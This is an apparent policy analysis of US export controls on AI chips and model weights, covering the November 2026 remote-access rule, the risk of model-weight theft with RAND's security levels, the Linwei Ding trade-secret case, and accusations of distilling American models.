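On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and issued new guidance, including a document on Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software or had them made with American equipment, so they were likely subject to US export controls through a foreign direct product rule. Anyone who bought or used them without permission therefore risked violating those controls. The first version of the announcement said this applied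 "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon removed those words.

In another document, BIS warned that an exporter might need a license to supply American chips to a cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in China, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning was narrow because a cloud company can usually find out where a customer is based but has little chance of learning whether a general-purpose model will end up with an intelligence agency.

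The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule also created a gap that BIS may not have intended. For the most powerful chips, the rule had made the 2023 headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, part of its worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could conclude that the headquarters test no longer applied either. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI companies may have used this gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through foreign subsidiaries.

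BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the headquarters requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule had never covered it. BIS also said that "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop what they were already doing. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that the headquarters test for less powerful controlled chips had stayed in its old place in the regulations, which supports BIS's reading but also shows how confusing the text had become.

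In the meantime BIS had loosened the rules for sales to China itself. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

Renting chips remained legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. One of the best-known suppliers was Megaspeed, based in Singapore. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, built data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

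### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule in mid-November 2026 and put it into effect on November 19. In its press release, BIS attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and said it had acted on their instructions. BIS normally drafts its own rules and sends them to other agencies for comment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

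BIS also issued the rule without the usual prior notice and public comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which describes it as an important step toward keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands".

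The rule's term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", comes from Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". BIS applies it even to ordinary AI chips, so the term does not indicate how capable a model is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by what a hostile government could do with advanced models. Its examples include developing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". It does not explain the last term. Since all the examples are uses of AI, the phrase probably means using AI to steal, though what is stolen could well be another company's AI.

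#### What the rule removed

The same document repealed most of the diffusion rule. Gayed, who writes an investor newsletter and strongly favors the repeal, gives an itemized list:

- ECCN 4E091, the classification for model weights, along with its license requirement and the definition of "model weights".
- The foreign direct product rule that covered weights trained abroad on American chips.
- Red Flag 28, the warning sign for cloud companies with foreign customers.
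- The worldwide license requirement for chips, the country groups and the quotas.
- License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which had allowed trusted recipients to receive chips and weights, and License Exception Low Processing Performance.

It is less clear whether the data-center authorization survived. Gayed says in one passage that BIS removed the caps on approved data centers and in another that it removed the whole framework. The authorization came from a separate 2024 rule, and BIS describes the repeal as undoing the changes that the diffusion rule made. A repeal limited to those changes would abolish the universal and national versions of the authorization but restore the 2024 original. If BIS removed the whole framework, operators would again need a license for each shipment.

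Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some parts of the diffusion rule, including License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies send chips abroad for manufacturing work, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS can therefore still regulate chips made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Brazil. BIS also restored the older license requirements for D:5 countries and for two other country groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

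The repeal removed 4E091, the control on model weights, without replacing it. A closed-weight model is still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but a developer selling a copy abroad would usually need a license only if the buyer, destination or intended use was restricted for another reason. BIS had justified the 2025 control by the danger that a stolen or resold model would let China avoid the chip controls. Although it has dropped that control, BIS has now strengthened the chip controls it was meant to protect.

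### Section 744.24, step by step

The main new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

1. **Are the items covered?** The control applies to the advanced chips and computers in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, to related products and to the software and technology that go with them. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Putting a covered American chip inside a foreign-made server makes no difference, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

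2. **Who will use the computing power?** The control covers customers with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin counts, and so does indirect access, for example through a reseller.

3. **How much will they get?** The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, and anything above it is "significant". The count covers a single data center or a group of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three such buildings cannot stay under the threshold by putting a third of a Chinese customer's chips in each.

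4. **Does the exporter know?** The license requirement depends on knowledge, in the broad sense of the EAR, at the time of the transaction. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

5. **Is the customer running a recommender system?** BIS exempted the commercial systems that choose which products or videos to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese online shop can therefore keep renting chips in Europe to suggest shoes to its customers. The need for such an exemption suggests that BIS considered the control to cover running a Chinese company's software as well as training its models.

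If the control covers a transaction, BIS reviews the license application case by case, with no presumption of denial. A company that rents computing power to a Chinese company may therefore still get a license.

#### Chips that are already abroad

BIS relied on the broad meaning of an in-country transfer to cover existing data centers, which a control on future shipments would have missed. For example, a data center in Johor that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks would need a license once it began renting more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company, because the rental counts as a transfer even if the machines stay where they are. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who took no part in the original sale.

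Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can no longer control the chips these operators already have, but it can restrict the spare parts their data centers need and the new chips they will need within a few years. Operators that plan to stay in business therefore have a lot to lose, more than those that intend to run their existing chips until they wear out.

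Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS's rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Operators that relied for years on BIS's 2009 and 2014 letters about cloud computing may want to dispute those assertions, since they could affect liability for past conduct.

### Five countries with their own license requirement

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says chips sent to these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of being diverted elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

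Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, as long as a party to the transaction files the required reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly, and Gayed says the first cycle starts on December 1, 2026. Gayed, who is recommending Nvidia's shares, argues that the exemption favors American cloud companies over local ones in some of the world's fastest-growing markets. The advantage is real, because Microsoft can add chips in Kuala Lumpur without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply.

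The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American company in Malaysia still needs a license under section 744.24 if it rents enough computing power to a Chinese customer. The table applies the rules to some examples with H100 chips, assuming that the exporter knows who will use them and that no other exception applies.

| Owner and location of the data center | Use of the chips | License needed? |
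|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Any number, for local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, in Malaysia | Any number, for local customers | No, but someone must file reports |
| American company, in Malaysia | 1,000, to train a Chinese company's model | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| German company, in Germany | 500, to train a Chinese company's model | No, because 7.9 million TPP is under the threshold |
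| German company, in Germany | 1,000, to train a Chinese company's model | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| German company, in Germany | 1,000, for a Chinese shop's recommender system | No, because of the exemption |
| Chinese company, in Germany | Any number | Yes, because of the owner's headquarters |

BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

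Since early 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced chip made for a designer it has not approved is a restricted AI chip, unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. A less noticed part of the new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is in a country that faces a license requirement. TechSpot expects this to make it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

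### What 758 chips can do

A data center can rent up to 757 H100s to a Chinese customer without a license under section 744.24, because each chip has a TPP of 15,832 and the threshold is a combined 12 million. The limit is lower for newer chips. For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it is 333.

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model whose training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, gives a sense of what this amount of computing power can produce. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% of the maximum speed is a reasonable assumption. The cluster's useful speed is then

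758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second,

and the time it needs to repeat the training run is

(3.3 × 10^24) / (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about 127 days.

That is a little over four months. With 757 chips, which need no license, the run would take about four hours longer. The estimate is probably slightly optimistic. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and at that rate 757 chips would need about five months.

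So the threshold does not prevent a Chinese company from using legally rented chips in a single data center to train a model like one that caused widespread surprise when it came out in December 2024. It does hinder training a current frontier model, because a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old control on weights, would take the same cluster more than ten years, and the largest training runs are now well past that size.

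BIS says the rule aims to prevent access to computing power on a scale that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is better suited to restricting training, because running a trained model takes far less computing power, as does most of the work that follows the main training run. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on a further ten billion tokens of text would take roughly 2.2 × 10^21 operations, which 757 H100s could finish in about two hours at the same efficiency. A company that trained its main model on chips inside China could therefore do a lot of useful work on a rented cluster below the limit.

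TPP measures speed, so the threshold also does not depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. A Chinese startup that rents 10,000 H100s for a weekend would be far above the limit, although it could perform only about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's training in that time. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year would stay below the limit, yet could perform enough operations to train DeepSeek-V3 nearly three times.

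BIS could lower the threshold, but the rule would affect many more ordinary customers, such as a Chinese carmaker that rents a few hundred chips in Germany to simulate crashes. The agency has not said how it arrived at 12 million, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the number and the method of adding up chips. The method is somewhat unclear. BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests that each customer has its own limit, while Morrison Foerster describes the total supplied to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. If five unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 chips in one data center, the operator needs a license only if their chips are counted together.

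### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

Companies that depend on American suppliers appear to be taking the rule seriously. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Data centers with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans. This all happened within about two weeks, before BIS had punished anyone.

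A rule on renting chips will not deter smugglers who already ignore the ban on sending them to China. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip supply chain, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so this would be on the order of a million H100s, or twenty times the old quota for a middle-group country.

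The estimate relies partly on private data, but the trade statistics behind it are public. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap has legal explanations. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices they cite are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and about right for one full of AI chips. This makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but it does not establish the number of chips.

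Hidden customers may be harder to detect than hidden chips. A data center operator knows who pays the bill, but a Chinese company can pay through a reseller in Singapore or a new firm with foreign directors. The rule covers indirect access and requires operators to look into ownership, so the arrangement is clearly illegal if the operator knows about it. But the operator has a financial reason not to look very hard, and BIS would need to investigate private contracts in countries where it has few staff and no power to search.

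Splitting an order may not be illegal. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators and stay under the threshold with each. Training a single large model across all four clusters would be slow and difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the company could easily use them for separate jobs, such as running four copies of a finished model. If the company connects the clusters itself, it is debatable whether they become "linked data centers", and an operator would have no obvious way to find out.

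Enforcement also depends on the Commerce Department, which, if McGuire is right, never wanted the rule. Case-by-case review lets the department approve or refuse almost any application.

The largest gap is inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia. BIS would have trouble closing this gap with a rule about moving chips. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access wherever the computer is.

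## The risk that model weights are stolen

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its 2025 control on model weights partly by the danger of theft. Now that BIS has repealed the control, anyone who wants to restore it has to show that theft is a serious risk and that a license requirement would reduce it. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers spend a great deal of money to produce a model's weights, but copying them costs almost nothing.
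2. Nobody can recall a stolen copy.
3. State-backed thieves want the weights of the best models.
4. Each additional site that stores the weights adds a chance of losing them.

The conclusion is that the government should limit how many copies of the model weights go abroad and set rules for storing them, both of which a license requirement can do.

### Why someone would steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cites reports that GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Drives large enough to hold the weights cost a few hundred dollars.

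The thief would also need the model's architecture and enough chips to run it. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information and many employees have to know it. A Chinese company would need a large number of chips to serve millions of customers with a stolen model, but an intelligence agency would need far fewer to use it for a few hacking operations.

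A stolen model loses value as better models come out, so a company that relied on theft to keep up with American developers would have to steal a new one every few months. Someone who wanted a model for one dangerous purpose would need to steal only one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, warns that malicious actors who stole the weights of the most capable models could speed up cyberattacks or create new pandemics.

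The evidence that foreign governments want model weights is mostly indirect. RAND points to serious breaches at Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. These show that attackers can get into organizations that spend heavily on security, but they don't show what attackers would look for at an AI company. US officials also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, which suggests strong demand for the models' abilities. But a company that can get much of what it wants through distillation has less reason to try to steal the weights.

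### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Suppose a developer stores a model at *n* sites, and each has the same chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year. If the sites are independent, the chance that all of them stay secure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each site holding the weights independently had a 2% risk of theft a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 2% with one site, about 18% with ten (1 − 0.98^10), and about 33% with twenty. Additional years have the same effect as additional sites, so the chance with ten sites over five years would be about 64%.

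If a developer copies its weights to ten data centers, a thief can steal the whole model from any one of them, because each holds a complete copy.

Real sites are not equally secure. If nine sites have a risk of 0.5% each and one has a risk of 10%, the total risk is about 14%. Closing the weak site would lower it to 4.4%, while closing a strong one would lower it only to 13.5%. A determined attacker will also look for the weakest copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves get around otherwise good security.

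Real sites are not independent either, because a company's data centers often run the same software and the same administrators may have access to several of them. Suppose there is a 1.5% chance that a flaw common to all ten sites exposes the weights, and each site adds a separate risk of 0.5%. The risk at each site is still about 2%, but the risk for all ten together is about 6%, not the 18% given by the simple formula. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of adding a site, unless the new site is unusually weak. There are no good public data on *p*, so the real total is unknown.

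### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated how feasible each was for five groups of attackers. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
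|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with few copies and close monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
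| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers |

The same government could be behind an attack at either of the top two security levels, SL4 and SL5. Leading state hackers can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful of operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

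RAND based the levels on expert judgment, and the experts agreed mainly about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Most agreed that insiders are a significant risk, which SL2 does not address.

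### What level developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies broadly at SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She added that the companies do not state their levels publicly. These estimates are informed guesses rather than the results of inspections. If they are right, a capable government that tried hard enough could probably steal an American developer's weights.

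The companies' own policies are not much more informative. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the framework does not specify the measures behind those levels, which the company expects to "evolve substantially". Anthropic says it has implemented a standard meant to protect its weights from most attackers, but the standard does not guarantee protection from the most capable ones.

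Companies have a good reason not to publish full descriptions of their defenses, which would help attackers. But withholding those details also makes it difficult to verify what they do publish. Brundage (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

### Known leaks

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA, leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, leaked in 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given approved researchers access to the LLaMA weights, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. These cases support the premise that additional copies are risky, though the weak point was a person with permission to hold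 the weights rather than poor physical security.

There is no known public report of a government or criminal group stealing the weights of a frontier model, but this is only weak evidence that it has not happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced hackers go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk exposure because the model would behave like the original, but an intelligence agency could use it in secret without that risk.

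### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known theft from an American AI company involved technical documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) says he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During that period, Ding discussed becoming the chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

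In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Jurors heard that he had applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and written that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence of intent or knowledge was insufficient, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's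 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The theft convictions stood, and each count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge also imposed two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

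In this case, an employee of a company known for good security was able to copy secret documents for almost a year. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Stealing weights this way would probably be harder. Two thousand pages might take up less than a gigabyte, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, and a company can watch for transfers that large.

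In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish weights from the know-how for building better models. A developer can keep weights on a few central servers, but know-how spreads through code, documents and conversations. It is also very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with this know-how might be able to train a competitive model without stealing anyone's weights, and a control on weights would not prevent this.

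The Ding case is therefore good evidence that insiders are a danger and that there is commercial demand in China for American AI secrets, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to steal model weights.

### Whether a license requirement would help

A license requirement can reduce the number of lawful copies abroad and require that the rest be secure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a federal cloud standard, FedRAMP High, in the security conditions of its 2025 rule, and RAND lists the same standard among the measures for SL4. Those conditions did not apply to weights stored in the United States, where the leading developers were probably at about SL3, so BIS would have required stronger protection for copies abroad than for the originals.

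In the example with one weak site, suppose the site with a 10% risk is the developer's own network in the United States, and the nine with a 0.5% risk are secure data centers abroad. Banning all nine foreign copies would lower the total risk from 14% to 10%. Halving the risk at home would lower it to about 9%, and the developer could keep its foreign sites. If the weak site is abroad instead, refusing a license for that one copy would lower the total risk to 4.4%. The numbers are invented, but the value of a license requirement depends on where the weakest copy is. That could plausibly be the developer's own network, because its researchers need to work with the weights every day.

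Sending stolen weights abroad without an export license would be a further violation, but that is unlikely to deter someone already committing a serious crime by breaking into a server in California. The 2025 control would also have done little about insiders, because it exempted most employees.

Supporters of licensing can reply that fewer sites are easier to defend. RAND's study recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and describes this as a prerequisite for many other protections. A developer with three sites can also spend more on guards and testing at each one than a developer with thirty. These are good reasons to have fewer copies, but a license requirement limits only the copies abroad. A developer that cannot get a license for a site in Frankfurt may open another one in Ohio, leaving the total unchanged.

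The location of a copy can still matter a great deal. RAND warns that organizations will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. Physical security is not much help against a government that can seize the building or threaten the staff. This is a strong reason to refuse licenses for certain countries but a weaker reason to require a license for every country, though a worldwide requirement makes it harder to send a copy through a third country.

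### Security standards and criminal law

A mandatory security standard could cover a developer's weights wherever it stores them, including in the United States. In a separate report, RAND outlines several ways to set up security standards. The government could enforce them for developers of high-risk models, the only option that would bind unwilling developers. It could instead authorize developers for federal use if they meet its standards. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with technical help and intelligence from the government.

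A standard could be expensive. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to interfere with productivity and collaboration, and some measures would take years because they involve redesigning data centers. RAND also acknowledges that a very prescriptive standard can lead a company to focus on a list of requirements instead of its own weaknesses. The government would also need inspectors with enough access and expertise to tell whether a company had complied.

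Licensing has some practical advantages because BIS already has a licensing system and can require a foreign customer to accept security conditions before receiving a copy of the weights. A standard that applied only to American developers might not cover that customer.

Criminal law mostly applies after a theft. It can deter an employee who lives in the United States, although Ding's sentence of less than a year may seem short to someone who could sell a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It is less effective against hackers who work for a foreign government and never leave their own country.

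Sanctions can reach some people whom prosecutors cannot. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act allows the government to sanction foreigners who steal important American trade secrets or benefit from the theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the law's first use, in February 2026, against a Russian citizen and two companies. Sanctions could make it costly for a company to do business with a stolen model, but they would not stop the company from using the weights in its own country.

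The table compares the likely effects on four ways of losing weights.

| Threat | License requirement | Mandatory security standard | Criminal law and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hackers break into an American server | Almost no effect | Makes the theft harder | Weak deterrent |
| An employee in the United States copies the weights | Little effect | Makes the theft harder | Some deterrent |
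| Thieves take a copy from a data center abroad | Fewer copies, with better security | Makes the theft harder if the standard covers the site | Depends partly on local police |
| A foreign customer passes on its lawful copy | Lets BIS screen the customer first | Little effect | Some deterrent if the customer has business in the United States |

A license requirement is most useful in the last case, because a customer entitled to hold the weights does not have to defeat any security system to pass them on. A security standard would do much more against break-ins and dishonest employees in the United States. The government could also combine the two by setting one security standard for American developers and requiring foreign recipients to meet it as a condition of their licenses.

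## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

Even a developer with perfect security sends its model's answers to customers around the world, and a competitor can collect those answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The 2025 control on model weights would not have prevented this because it did not cover API access.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. A company that wants to distill a teacher usually proceeds as follows:

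1. It writes prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as several thousand programming problems.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers. With programming it can run the code to see whether it works, and in other subjects it may use a model to score them.
4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

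In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, it tries to minimize

**L = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))**

Here *q* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. A token with a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the total. If training raises the probability to 80%, the same token adds 0.22.

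The teacher's reasoning is more useful to the student than a bare answer. When asked for 17 × 24, a teacher that answers only "408" gives the student one fact, while a teacher that writes out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 also gives it an example of a method that works for other numbers.

A company can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the student can learn solutions the teacher would not have written.

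Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the probability the large model assigned to every possible next token, while an API customer usually sees only the token the model produced.

A distillation project can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

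### How it differs from taking the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities, including any that nobody has discovered. A student model acquires mainly what the examples demonstrate. If the examples all concern programming, the student will probably not become much better at medicine. It also has its own architecture and weights, and its developer must already have trained it well enough to learn from the examples. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model.

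The distiller also has to start again when the teacher model improves. Someone who steals a model's weights faces a similar problem. But a developer can keep its weights private, while it can't sell access to a model without giving out the answers that distillers use.

The two methods also differ in their effect on safeguards. A stolen model comes with safeguards that the thief has to remove, while a student has only those that its own developer adds or that the examples happen to teach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections against uses such as making biological weapons. This concern is reasonable, especially if the developer then publishes the weights. But it depends on the dangerous abilities having transferred, and a company that collects answers about programming gets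 few examples of how to make a pathogen.

### The companies' accusations

OpenAI sent its complaint to the House committee on China in a February 2026 memo. Yusuf Mahmood cited the memo that April in written testimony to the committee about what he called "imitation models". The companies that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused by then included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

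Anthropic said in its own report on February 23 that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and handling politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors |
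| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In some prompts, it asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer Claude had already given. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

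Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in who was responsible. It relied on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched the Moonshot data to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with the company's published product plans.

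This is fairly strong evidence about who sent the prompts, although Anthropic did not publish the underlying records and has a stake in the claim, since it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. The evidence about the prompts' purpose is a little weaker. Anthropic said they differed from normal use in their volume, structure and focus. But some of MiniMax's exchanges may have been ordinary work, because US agencies later reported that the company also used Anthropic's coding tool to write its own software. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved a model.

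### The government's accusations

The White House also addressed the issue on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, signed it. According to Axios, Kratsios accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation campaigns but also argued that distilled models might prove fragile.

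In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to CyberScoop, he gave no details of how the government reached that conclusion. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

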